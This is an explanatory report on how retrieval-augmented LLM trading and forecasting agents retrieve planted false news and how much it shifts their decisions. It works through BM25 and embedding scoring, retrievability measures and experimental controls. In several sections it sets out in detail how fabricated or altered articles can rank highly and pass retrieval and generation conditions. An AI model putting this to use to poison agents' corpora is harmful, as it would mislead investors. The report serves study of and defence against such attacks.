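# Why retrieval-augmented LLM agents find some false texts and not others, and when those texts change financial decisions

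## How an LLM agent finds and uses documents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by continuing the text it is given. Developers train it on a fixed body of writing, so on its own it has no information about events after training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation can supply that information by using a search system to find documents relevant to a question and add them to the model's input before it answers. A system that also uses those documents to take actions, such as ordering shares, is a retrieval-augmented agent. The documents the agent can search are its corpus, and the text in the model's input when it makes a decision is its context.

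A false text in the corpus can affect an agent only once it reaches the model's context, and several components lie between the corpus and the context. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) groups them into indexing, retrieval, generation and orchestration. The orchestration part decides which of the others runs and when.

### One trading day

In an invented example, an agent manages a small share portfolio that includes a chip maker. At seven in the morning, a little-known news site publishes a false report that the chip maker has lost its largest customer.

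An agent can see a document only after a crawler, a program that visits websites and copies what it finds, has picked it up. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built a corpus of 17.4 million English articles from about 10,600 publishers using Common Crawl News, a public archive of crawled news. They dated each article by when it was crawled because the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029. A crawled article can carry a date, a publisher's name, and other labels that nobody has checked.

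Indexing software then prepares the article for search, usually by cutting it into passages. For *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) cut their two-week news archives into 220-word passages, producing between 2,867 and 4,521 per archive. Passages lose the coherence of the longer text, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a denial in an article's last paragraph can end up in a different passage from the claim it denies.

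The index also stores whatever the search will later compare. Two methods are common:

- BM25 is a scoring rule that ranks documents by the query words they contain. Rare words count for more than common ones, and the rule corrects for the length of the document. The false report does well under BM25 if it repeats the chip maker's name and the other words that somebody would type.
- An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts on similar matters lie close together. Dense retrieval ranks documents by how close their embeddings lie to the query's embedding. It can match a report about "losing a major buyer" to a query about "customer concentration", although the two share no important word.

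A query is the text the agent sends to the search system. The agent usually writes it itself, and whoever wrote the false report does not see it. Half an hour before the market opens, the agent in the example might search for the chip maker's name with "news" or "demand outlook". Wang and colleagues describe systems that rephrase a question from several angles, break it into smaller questions, or have the model guess an answer and search for text resembling the guess. Lu and Zhang's forecasters search with the original question plus five queries the model generates.

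The retriever returns only the highest-ranked passages, five in Zhang and Stadie's simplest systems. Many systems merge a BM25 ranking with a dense one and pass the merged list to a reranker, a slower model that reorders the results. Zhang and Stadie call this the common enterprise configuration. A system may then filter the results. Lu and Zhang retrieve twenty articles, have a language model rate the relevance of each from 1 to 6, and in their standard setting keep at most ten that score 4 or more. The model then condenses the remaining articles into bullet points.

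The remaining text goes into the model's context, and the model makes a decision. Lu and Zhang's systems produce five separate forecasts and report the median probability. A trading agent has to produce an order. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) describe an agent that takes in a market snapshot (opening, high, low and closing prices, trading volume and technical indicators) and text from news, social media and company data. It returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and two prices for closing the position later, one to take a profit and one to cap a loss. Their reference agent makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now superseded model, which they argue is realistic for a retail trader who wants speed at low cost. This agent receives its text from a feed and writes no queries, so its exposure to false texts depends on which headlines the feed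 passes on, for instance the top few per stock per day.

If the false report about the chip maker ranks third in a system that returns five passages, the model reads it alongside four genuine ones, and the agent may well sell. If the same report ranks sixth, the model never reads it and the agent holds, even though the report's content is identical.

### Kinds of false text, and who can publish them

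The report in the example is a fabricated article, a news text about an invented event. An altered article is a genuine text in which somebody has changed a fact, figure, cause or direction. If the chip maker announced that orders had risen by 4 percent, an altered article might report a 4 percent fall and leave every other sentence unchanged. The difference matters at every step because an altered article keeps nearly all the wording of real news. Zhang and Stadie found that a filter that removed fabricated articles let through a genuine article with one edited figure.

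Neither kind needs to contain instructions to the model. Much research on language model security concerns prompt injection, where a planted text contains instructions for the model to follow in place of its original ones. The articles in Zhang and Stadie's experiments only report an event, and the system draws its own conclusion, as its owner built it to do.

Not every false text in a corpus was written to fool a machine. Wang and colleagues observe that most retrieval methods are built on the assumption that their sources are reliable, although even PubMed, the widely used database of medical literature, contains fraudulent publications. A search system returns such a paper for the same reasons that it returns a planted one. True reports can mislead as well. When Lu and Zhang ran their forecasters without planted articles, the systems still went badly wrong on questions where genuine coverage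 suggested the wrong answer, as with a reported letter of apology from Zelensky to Trump. The models were small open ones (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B), and larger models may be harder to mislead. Lu and Zhang interpret the errors as a sign that the model treats anything on topic as strong evidence. If they are right, part of the damage that researchers attribute to false news comes from the model relying too heavily on relevant news of any kind.

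Experimenters usually write and plant the false passages themselves, because they then know which passages are false and can run the same question with and without them. The resulting rates describe deliberately false text, and are much weaker evidence about honest mistakes or outdated figures in the archive.

Getting a text into a news corpus is easy. As Zhang and Stadie note, the commercial search services that forecasting systems use include not only major publishers but also paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets, through which anyone can publish. Fabricated press releases had moved share prices this way before language models were involved. Lu and Zhang add self-owned websites, content farms and sites that imitate news agencies to these channels. Wang and Saxena assume only an ordinary account on a platform such as X or Reddit.

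In all three studies, the publisher cannot change or observe the model, the retriever or the queries. Earlier research on poisoned retrieval assumed a much stronger attacker. According to Zhang and Stadie, attackers in that research tuned their passages against a known retriever or model, or inserted many documents at once. The publisher in Wang and Saxena's study also has no capital and no access to a broker.

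Zhang and Stadie assume that the attacker knows the question the system will answer, which makes the publisher's task easier. This is reasonable for a well-known share or a public betting market, because thousands of people ask whether the price will rise this week. It is less clearly reasonable for an analyst with an unusual question, which the publisher would have to guess.

### Why finance is the main case

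Financial decisions depend on fresh news, and researchers can compare the record of a trade with the trade that would otherwise have happened. Even a very short text can move a market. On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped about 143 points, from 14,697 to 14,554. The Associated Press (2013) put the fall at more than 150 points and reported that crude oil and the yield on ten-year US government bonds also dipped. International Business Times, citing Reuters, reported a paper loss of $136.5 billion for the broader S&P 500 index.

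Prices recovered within minutes, and AP issued its denial at 1:12 p.m. The message had never appeared on AP's news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out, so a trader who checked the wire would have found nothing to support it. American prosecutors later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* includes the false tweet among the allegations but identifies the victim only as a prominent media organization.

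The hoax predates LLM agents by a decade and is evidence about markets rather than retrieval. Wang and Saxena use it to argue that the exposure has since grown. An agent may take in any public post, so a hoaxer may no longer need a trusted account. An agent can also take a position on its own, whereas a supervised trading desk had a few minutes to doubt the tweet. Many agents reading the same feed under similar instructions could also all trade the same way at once, they argue. But their benchmark counts changed decisions, roughly 10,000 of them on 15 US stocks, so applying the results to a market-wide movement is an extrapolation.

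Retail brokers began to let such agents trade in 2026. On 27 May, the US broker Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading, which connects a customer's own AI agent to a separate account holding only the money the customer puts there. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported the launch the same day. The product covered only shares at first, and Robinhood warns in its disclosures that the agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes an example request to "look at news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" and build a case for and against a stock. To carry out this request, an agent has to follow steps much like those described above.

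Interactive Brokers started more cautiously, requiring the client to approve every trade under the integration with Anthropic's Claude that it announced on 1 June (Interactive Brokers, 2026). On 21 October, it launched a service that lets the agent submit orders alone, according to Inskip (2026) in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* says the service requires an individual account without borrowing, cash moved into a separate partition, and at least ten earlier trades of $100 or more, over two weeks, that the client approved one at a time.

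Inskip counted seven US brokers, out of the 14 she tests, that run their own server for AI agents, and all seven servers date from 2026. The brokers differ in whether a person must approve an agent's orders. TradeStation holds every order until the customer confirms it. Robinhood has an approval setting that is off by default for outside agents, but its *Put institutional power to work* describes approval as on by default for the broker's own built-in agents. At Public, the customer approves a strategy once and the agent then trades unattended. By contrast, Morgan Stanley keeps third-party agents off its platforms, and the head of Charles Schwab receives a daily count of the attempts his firm has blocked, according to Mediafax's *Marile bănci din SUA blochează accesul agenților AI la conturile clienților*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters.

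Not all of these agents trade on news. Most of the examples that Interactive Brokers gives for its autonomous service are price rules, such as closing any position that falls 15 percent below its cost. An agent that only follows such a rule does not read articles, so a false article cannot affect it directly.

### Retrieval and decision

An agent that reads the news is exposed to a false text when its search returns the text and the text enters its context. The text influences the agent if it then changes the agent's forecast or action. A system can be vulnerable to exposure but fairly resistant to influence, or vice versa.

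Zhang and Stadie show this by running their attacks in two ways. In the first, called forced exposure here, they put the fabricated article straight into the context. In the second, they add it to the archive and let the system search for itself. They used five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash), though not every model in every system. On stock questions, under forced exposure, a forecaster that searches once reversed 80 percent of the forecasts that had opposed the article, but its own search found the article in only 17 percent of runs. They also rebuilt the AIA Forecaster, a system in commercial use in which ten agents search separately, and replaced the web with the frozen archive. This system reversed a smaller share of opposing forecasts under forced exposure, 54 percent, but found the article far more often, in 88 percent of runs.

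The first system would look more vulnerable in a test that only forces the article into the context, and the second would look more vulnerable in a test that only counts retrievals. A test of any agent and any false text should therefore measure both whether the agent's search returns the text and whether the decision changes once the model has read it.

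## Measuring how often a false text is retrieved

How often an agent's search returns a false text depends on which queries the agent sends and how many results it reads. Search researchers developed a measure of this for ordinary documents long before LLM agents existed, and it also works for false texts, given carefully chosen queries.

### Retrievability

Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, proposed scoring each document in a corpus by how readily a search system returns it. Until then, researchers had mostly judged search systems by the quality of their results and by their efficiency. The retrievability of a document d is

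r(d) = Σ w(q) × f(d, q)

The sum runs over every query q the system might receive. The weight w(q) is the likelihood of query q, and f(d, q) is 1 if d ranks within a chosen cutoff, such as the top five, and 0 otherwise. If the weights add up to 1, r(d) is the probability that the system returns d for a query drawn at random according to those weights.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example sends three kinds of query about the chip maker. The corpus contains the false report about the lost customer and a genuine article about a new factory.

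| Query | Weight | Rank of the false report | Rank of the factory article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name and "news" | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| "Demand outlook" | 0.3 | 9 | 4 |
| "Customer concentration" | 0.2 | 2 | 12 |

With a cutoff of five, the false report scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the factory article scores 0.3. If the agent read ten passages instead, the scores would be 1.0 and 0.8, halving the gap between the two documents from 0.4 to 0.2.

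*Accessibility in Information Retrieval* (Azzopardi and Vinay, 2024, first presented in 2008) also gives a version with no sharp cutoff, in which a document counts for less the lower it ranks. That version suits a person who may or may not scroll down. The cutoff version better suits an agent that puts exactly five passages into its context.

The formula does not depend on whether a document is true, or even whether it answers the query. Azzopardi and Vinay suggest comparing the average scores of groups of documents, and they mention that high scores for spam pages would be a reason to adjust the system. An experimenter could compare false and genuine articles in the same way.

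A false report aimed at a single question will have a tiny score across all the queries that a news archive receives, since almost none of them concern the chip maker. It can still rank first for the queries that matter to a trader. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2023), in *Findability*, average only over the queries to which a document is relevant. On three standard test collections, their measure was almost uncorrelated with retrievability (correlations between −0.13 and 0.04).

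### Inequality between documents

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, condenses the scores of a whole corpus into one number. With N documents in ascending order of score, where r(i) is the score of the i-th document, it is

G = Σ (2i − N − 1) × r(i) / (N × Σ r(i))

The coefficient is 0 if every document has the same score and approaches 1 if only one document in a large corpus has a nonzero score. For the two documents above, G is (0.7 − 0.3) / (2 × 1.0) = 0.2 with a cutoff of five, and about 0.06 with a cutoff of ten.

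G would be the same if the false report and the factory article swapped scores. A high G therefore means only that the system keeps returning the same few documents, which may all be genuine. To measure how exposed an agent is to a particular false text, an experimenter needs that text's own score.

A document can score zero because of how the retriever was trained or which queries users enter, not only because of its own content. Penha, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation*, studied dense retrieval for music, podcasts and books at Spotify. When they trained the retriever on a more varied set of generated queries, 9 percent of the tracks in a music collection went from a zero to a positive score. Suggesting broader queries to users had a similar effect on up to 12 percent of items.

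The choice of queries can also greatly change the measured inequality. Nobody has a complete list of the queries a system will receive, so researchers use a log of real searches or generate queries from the words in the corpus. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, compared queries from a 2006 log of AOL searches with queries generated in four ways, using BM25 throughout. On a collection of 528,155 news articles, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.31 with one generated set to 0.60 with the AOL log. Individual documents' scores from the AOL queries had a correlation of at most 0.21 with their scores from any generated set.

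Sinha and colleagues attribute the high AOL figure to users who were looking for one particular item. Those users were also searching the open web rather than this archive, so the log is an imperfect standard too. A trading agent's queries probably resemble neither kind, since a language model writes them. The safest way to measure a false report's retrievability for such an agent is to use queries recorded from the agent itself.

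A good search system should also produce some inequality. An article on interest rates answers more queries than an article on a small supplier, so the system should return it more often. A collection-wide Gini coefficient penalises this. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) correct for it by comparing documents within topics. They sorted about 101,000 real Bing queries into 5,000 groups of similar queries and computed retrievability and a Gini coefficient for each group. They then took the lowest, average and highest coefficient across groups. They used a score that falls as a document ranks lower, instead of a cutoff.

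The correction changed the order of the five systems Chang and colleagues tested. Across all queries, SPLADE, a retriever that learns how much weight to give each word, had the lowest coefficient (0.39) and BM25 the highest (0.47). On the within-topic average, SPLADE had the highest (0.31) and BM25 followed by a reranker had the lowest (0.28). These averages are close, and they note that the usual significance tests do not apply because each system yields only one coefficient per collection. Still, the within-topic comparison is the relevant one for false news, because a false report on the chip maker competes for a place in the context mainly with other reports on the chip maker.

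### Measures for planted texts

An experimenter who has planted a false text can also measure retrieval more directly:

- **Exposure rate** is the share of runs in which the false text enters the context. Zhang and Stadie count it after any filtering, so a passage that the system retrieves and then discards does not count. Where several agents work together, the experimenter must also specify whose context counts. The 88 percent given earlier for the rebuilt AIA Forecaster counts runs in which any of its ten agents found the article. The supervisor that writes the final forecast read it in 78 percent.
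- **Best rank** is the highest position that any of the false texts reaches. It distinguishes a near miss at rank 6 from a text at rank 600, although the exposure rate is zero for both if the agent reads five passages.
- **Share of the context** is the fraction of the words in the context that come from false texts. A false headline of 40 words beside four genuine passages of 220 words makes up about 4 percent.
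- **Misinformation exposure rate (MER)** is the share of retrieved items that are false. For the same headline it is 20 percent, because the headline is one item of five.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses MER to test a Bitcoin trading agent that retrieves news from a pool of genuine and altered items. MER needs a baseline because it rises with the number of false items in the pool, even if the retriever stays the same. Suppose 4 of the 20 items in a pool are false, and 2 of the 5 items the agent retrieves are false. MER is then 40 percent, twice the 20 percent that a retriever picking at random would average. If 10 of the 20 items were false, random picking would average 50 percent, so an MER of 40 percent would be below chance.

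A single search is weak evidence in either case. Picking items at random from the pool with four false items returns two or more of them about a quarter of the time, so the comparison needs many runs.

Liu and colleagues' method makes at most one altered version of each genuine item, so up to half of their pool may be false. The MERs they measured range from 35 to 73 percent across attack methods. If half the pool were false, the baseline would be 50 percent, and an MER of 35 percent would indicate that the retriever favoured genuine news.

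Agents with the same MER can also have very different exposure rates. An agent that reads five items per run has a MER of 20 percent if one item in every run is false, and its exposure rate is then 100 percent. It has the same MER if all five items are false in one run out of five and none are false in the others, but its exposure rate is then 20 percent.

### Separating exposure from influence

An agent's decision may change after it reads a false text, but it may also change when it has read nothing false. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same agent can buy in one run and hold in the next. The overall probability of a changed decision therefore has two parts:

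P(change) = P(exposed) × P(change if exposed) + P(not exposed) × P(change if not exposed)

Zhang and Stadie tested a system that searches once, the common enterprise configuration described earlier, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Its search found the fabricated article in about 15 percent of runs. Among forecasts that had opposed the article, 76 percent reversed when the search had found it and 20 percent reversed when it had not. The formula therefore gives an overall reversal rate of 0.15 × 0.76 + 0.85 × 0.20, or about 28 percent. About 17 of those 28 points come from runs in which the model never saw the article. The article raises the reversal rate by about 8 points over the 20 percent expected without it. These results are approximate because the exposure rate covers all forecasts, while the reversal rates cover only those that had opposed the article.

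Reporting only the 28 percent would overstate the article's overall effect on this system and understate how strongly the models follow the article once they read it. Estimating the parts separately takes four kinds of run.

Only runs in which the agent does its own retrieval can measure the exposure rate. The runs in which the search finds the false text also give some evidence of its influence, but they are not a fair sample. A search is probably more likely to return a false report about a company with little other news, and the report may influence the model's decision more when there is little other news.

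**Forced exposure** removes this problem because every question is tested with the false text, whether or not the search would have found it. Zhang and Stadie placed the false text first, above the same four genuine passages each time, and they treat the result as an upper bound on what the attack can do. Across five single-search systems, 82 percent of opposing stock forecasts reversed under forced exposure, fairly close to the 76 percent above. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) reports a test that uses forced exposure alone. Three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) each received 108 market snapshots of the same kind, either with no headline or with an unsourced report that the US markets regulator was investigating the company, and were asked for each decision three times. Comparing the two conditions measures the headline's influence, but not whether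 an agent's search would have found it.

Rerunning a system without any false text shows how often its decisions change by chance. When Zhang and Stadie ran the same system twice on stock questions with nothing planted, 17 percent of the relevant forecasts reversed, close to the 20 percent they saw when the search missed the false article. On prediction-market questions, the rate after a missed article was only 5 percent, so experimenters can't use the rate from one task for another. Liu and colleagues' attack success rate is the share of decisions that differ from the clean run, so it includes any that changed by chance.

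Memory complicates the rerun because an agent may sell today based on a false report it read last week, even if today's search returned only genuine news. If decisions on days when the agent retrieved no false text change more often than in a clean rerun, the excess is an estimate of this delayed effect.

**Using a genuine article as a placebo** shows how much of the effect comes from adding any new document. Zhang and Stadie ran this control, although they use the word "placebo" for their clean rerun. On stock questions, a genuine article in the same forced position changed 22 percent of decisions, compared with 64 percent for the fabricated article.

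They conclude that about a third of the effect comes from the new document and the rest from the invented claim. The second attribution is less secure, because the genuine article was one the system had not retrieved, whereas the fabricated one addressed the exact question. An equally relevant true article might have changed far more than 22 percent of decisions. That would fit Lu and Zhang's suggestion that models treat anything on topic as strong evidence. A stricter placebo would match the two articles for relevance as well as position.

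### What counts as a changed decision

Papers define attack success rate differently. Liu and colleagues count any change between buy, sell and hold as a success, even a move in the opposite direction to the false news. Wang and Saxena also count changed trading decisions, and report a mean success rate of 62 percent for fabricated information. Their reference agent (GPT-4o-mini) does no searching, so failure to retrieve the false text cannot lower that figure.

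A rule based on the action alone misses changes in the size of an order. If an agent meant to buy 100 shares but buys 10 after reading a false report, its decision counts as unchanged because it still bought. Counting every change in size would include trivial ones, such as buying 99 shares instead of 100, so a measure based on size needs a threshold.

On prediction-market questions, Zhang and Stadie count a forecast as changed when the probability crosses 0.5. A move from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore counts but one from 0.95 to 0.55 does not, even though the larger move would matter much more to someone betting on the forecast. On stock questions, they check whether the predicted return is positive or negative. They also use a measure with three outcomes (up, down, or too small to act on) and thresholds fixed in advance.

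The rate also depends on which decisions go into the denominator. Zhang and Stadie's main measure covers only forecasts that opposed the article at the start, because a forecast that already agreed with it has nothing to reverse. Forced exposure reversed 74 percent of these opposing forecasts on their 308 prediction-market questions, with the three models above and Grok 4.20. Of all forecasts in the same experiment, 52 percent changed sides.

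## Why similarity scores do not separate true from false

BM25 and embedding similarity both measure how well a document matches the query. Neither compares the document with the events it describes, so a false copy of a genuine article can score as high as the original, or higher.

### BM25 and an altered earnings report

The BM25 score of a document D for a query Q is

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k + 1) / (f(t, D) + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

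The sum runs over the words t in the query. The other symbols are:

- f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in D.
- IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is the weight for rarity. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n(t) is how many of them contain t.
- L is the length of D in words, and A is the average length in the corpus. A long document needs more occurrences of a word to earn the same score.
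- k sets how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, and b sets how much length matters. Typical values are 1.2 and 0.75.

Suppose the chip maker from the earlier example has the invented name Orvane and has just published its third-quarter results. The genuine report states that revenue rose 4 percent. An agent searches a corpus of 100,000 passages for "Orvane third quarter". If the report is of average length, its score is 19.65:

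| Query word | Passages containing it | Rarity weight | Times in the report | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orvane | 50 | 7.59 | 4 | 12.85 |
| third | 8,000 | 2.53 | 2 | 3.47 |
| quarter | 12,000 | 2.12 | 3 | 3.33 |

Now suppose somebody publishes a copy in which "rose" has become "fell". Neither word is in the query and the length is the same, so every term in the formula is the same and the two reports tie. Other changes to the report give these scores:

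| Version of the report | Score |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 19.65 |
| "rose" changed to "fell" | 19.65 |
| "4 percent" changed to "40 percent" | 19.65 |
| "third" changed to "second" throughout | 16.18 |
| "Orvane" changed to a rival's name throughout | 6.80 |

Replacing one word with another changes the score only if it adds or removes a query word, so the same edit can matter for one query and not for another. If the agent searched for "Orvane revenue fell", only the altered copy would gain points for "fell". With 10,000 passages containing that word, one occurrence adds 2.30 points, and the false report would rank first.

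### The embedding score

In dense retrieval, a model called an encoder produces the query's embedding, q, and the same encoder or a second one produces the document's, d. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of texts planted in retrieval systems, give two usual ways of comparing them. The inner product multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results:

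q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The cosine divides this by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, and the two scores are then equal. If d is the genuine report and d′ the altered copy, the difference between their scores is

q · d′ − q · d = q · (d′ − d)

The altered copy ranks higher whenever its similarity score exceeds the genuine report's. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an illustration. Let the query be (0.80, 0.60, 0), the genuine report (0.78, 0.60, 0.18) and the altered copy (0.78, 0.61, −0.14). The third number records whether revenue went up or down, and it differs clearly between the two reports. This difference doesn't affect the scores, because the query doesn't mention a direction and its third number is zero. The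 first numbers are equal, so the ranking depends on the second, where the change of wording happened to add 0.01. The altered copy scores 0.990 and the genuine report 0.984.

The value of q · (d′ − d) does not depend on what Orvane earned. If its revenue had really fallen, the three vectors and the ranking would be the same, and the report in first place would be the true one.

True statements could still get higher similarity scores if the encoder learned facts during training. A sentence naming the right capital of Canada might then score higher against a question about Canada than one naming the wrong capital. This can't help with quarterly results published after the encoder's training ended.

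### What embeddings miss

The three-number example was generous, because it assumed that the encoder registers a reversed direction clearly. In experiments, embeddings often barely register such changes.

**Negation.** *NevIR* (2023) tests retrievers on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as a box being locked or unlocked. Each pair has two queries, one for each document, and a retriever passes only if it ranks the right document first for both. A retriever that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times, so it fails every pair, while random ranking passes 25 percent of pairs. In 2023, every type of model scored below 25 percent except cross-encoders, which are rerankers that read the query and a document together.

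van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models, most of which now have successors. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large passed 22.6 percent of pairs, and the best embedding model, GritLM-7B, passed 39 percent. The best cross-encoder reached 65.2 percent (jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual), and o3-mini, a language model asked to put the documents in order, reached 77.3 percent. Reading the query and document together evidently helps. But each NevIR query makes clear which of the two documents it wants. A search for "Orvane third quarter" does not, so a reranker that handles negation perfectly would still have no reason to put the genuine report first.

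*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation because it kept the original search topics and changed only the documents. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct edited each document to support the opposite of one of its claims, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. Where the edit changed less than 2 percent of the characters, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58 percent of pairs and a Jina embedding model did so in 56 percent, both close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

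BM25 scored the original higher in 84 percent of the same kind of pair, which seems to contradict the tie in the Orvane example. Abrishamchian and colleagues do not explain the result, but given the formula, the edits must have removed query words or made the documents longer. Either is plausible when a language model rewrites a whole sentence about the topic's main point. If so, the 84 percent reflects how the edits were made, not an ability of BM25 to identify originals. Some pairs were also imperfect. Two people checked 120 of them, and one judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88 percent of cases, the other in only 58 percent.

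Contradictory statements tend to have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject. *CaseFacts* (2026) compared claims from different legal cases using Qwen3-Embedding-8B and found that contradictions were concentrated among pairs with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more. It therefore looked for contradictions only among the most similar pairs, to save computing time.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions that each set a numerical threshold, such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in the number, for instance 220 and 180. Across the models and 18 number formats, the right answer lay closer to the question 54 percent of the time; guessing would get 50 percent.

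Some results were better than the average. Qwen3-Embedding-8B got 70 percent right when numbers had a percent sign, but only 53 percent when they were integers with a comma, such as 3,035. An altered growth rate may therefore be easier to distinguish from the original than an altered revenue figure, at least when the query states a threshold. Surrounding text also made numbers harder to distinguish. When Deng and colleagues embedded sentences that differed only in the size of a shareholding, sentences with neighbouring values had a similarity close to 1. Most models did better once the financial context was removed from the questions and answers. A 220-word news passage surrounds a number with far more text than these sentences do, so its numbers may be even harder to distinguish.

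Deng and colleagues left out dates because they are more complex to compare. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) includes them in a small test of 40 documents in ten groups of four. In its example, records of a drug trial share nearly all their words but differ in the year, the trial phase and the measured value. Documents within a group had an average cosine similarity of 0.977. Embedding search ranked the right one first only 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random pick from the four. Because several details change at once, the test does not measure the effect of a wrong date alone.

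Replacing a name lowers a report's BM25 score only if the name is in the query. Replacing "Orvane" removed most of the report's score, but replacing the name of the customer that Orvane lost would not lower it unless the agent had searched for that customer.

Entirely invented texts can also score close to true ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked language models about researchers and compared the answers with reference descriptions. Answers that correctly identified the person had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference, while those that did not, many of them fluent inventions, averaged 0.80. The scores overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate the two groups. Invented texts can score high because they share a topic with true ones, as when an invented biography of a computer scientist discusses computer science or an invented report on a chip maker discusses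 its customers.

Company reports repeat much of their wording from year to year, so a change of one phrase can contain most of the new information. *Beyond Surface Similarity* (2024) found that existing embedding models were bad at detecting such changes between near-identical passages. A model trained on pairs that a language model had written for this task did better.

*FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025), a collection of 64 financial datasets for testing embeddings, includes this task and measures the rank correlation between each model's similarity scores and human ratings. Word counts reached 0.48, and the best embedding model, Echo, reached 0.44. Tang and Yang attribute this partly to boilerplate, the standard legal wording in annual reports, which adds noise to embeddings. The best embedding model for finding relevant documents, voyage-3-large, scored 0.75 on that task, on a scale from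 0 to 1, while word counts scored 0.21. The similarity result rests on only two English datasets, but it suggests that a model can be good at finding the right financial documents and poor at detecting what has changed in them.

### Two conditions for a planted text

Zou and colleagues set two conditions that a planted text must meet to change a system's answer. The retrieval condition, which corresponds to exposure in this report, requires the text to rank among the documents that the system returns for the question. The generation condition requires the language model to give the wrong answer when the planted text is its only context. This is a minimum form of influence, because a real context usually contains genuine passages too.

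A planted text must match the question and also give the model a wrong answer to repeat, and these conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeated the question would match it almost perfectly but contain no answer. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that a retriever's score can be unaffected by whether a document contains an answer. For each of 250 questions, the paper compared two documents, one opening with the answer and the other with a sentence that mentions only the subject. The two Dragon retrievers tended to score the first document higher, while Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled queries, tended to score it lower. The retrievers tested are small, older models, and for several of them, brevity and other features of form affected the score more than the presence of the answer did.

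Zou and colleagues showed that planted texts can still meet both conditions. Without access to the retriever, they planted five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million and got the language model to give their chosen wrong answer to 97 percent of questions on one dataset. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, have long been superseded, and five texts written for one known question give an attacker a better chance than a single news article would.

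An altered article easily meets the retrieval condition because it keeps the wording that made the original rank well. In the Orvane example, changing one word leaves the BM25 score the same but reverses what a reader would conclude about the company. Liu and colleagues keep only edits that stay close to the original Bitcoin news, so their method is likely to preserve much of the original's ranking.

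A fabricated article has no original to inherit from, and it can fail the retrieval condition in several ways:

- It may be about the wrong company. A hoax about Orvane's supplier could matter a great deal to Orvane's share price, but if it never mentions Orvane, a search for that name gives it little or no credit under BM25. Dense retrieval might still find it if the encoder places the two companies close together.
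- It may use words that no query contains. A post that refers to the company only by a nickname and the lost customer only by a project's code name scores zero under BM25 for "Orvane third quarter". An encoder that has never seen the nickname may do no better.
- It may answer a question that nobody asks. A false claim that Orvane has changed its auditor is on topic in a broad sense, but the agent's searches for earnings and demand will probably return passages on those subjects first.

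### Whether better retrievers would help

Much of this evidence concerns weaknesses that developers could fix, so better retrievers should reduce at least some kinds of error. For example, a retriever that reliably distinguished the second quarter from the third would return fewer reports from the wrong quarter. It would also return fewer false texts that match the query only loosely.

The falsehoods that remain are the ones that match the query well. If an agent asks whether Orvane has lost its largest customer, a fabricated article saying it has is highly relevant. A more precise retriever may rank that article higher than a weaker one would, above genuine articles that discuss Orvane's customers in general. The same difficulty arises with *CoDeR* (2026), which trains a retriever to separate documents that satisfy a condition in the query from documents that state the opposite. For the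 query "Orvane revenue fell", a retriever that did this perfectly would rank the altered report above the genuine one.

Better retrieval has also brought little improvement in detecting small changes. In Tang and Yang's financial tests, the retrieval score rose from 0.02 for BERT, an encoder from 2018, to 0.75 for voyage-3-large, but agreement with human similarity ratings rose only from 0.38 to 0.41.

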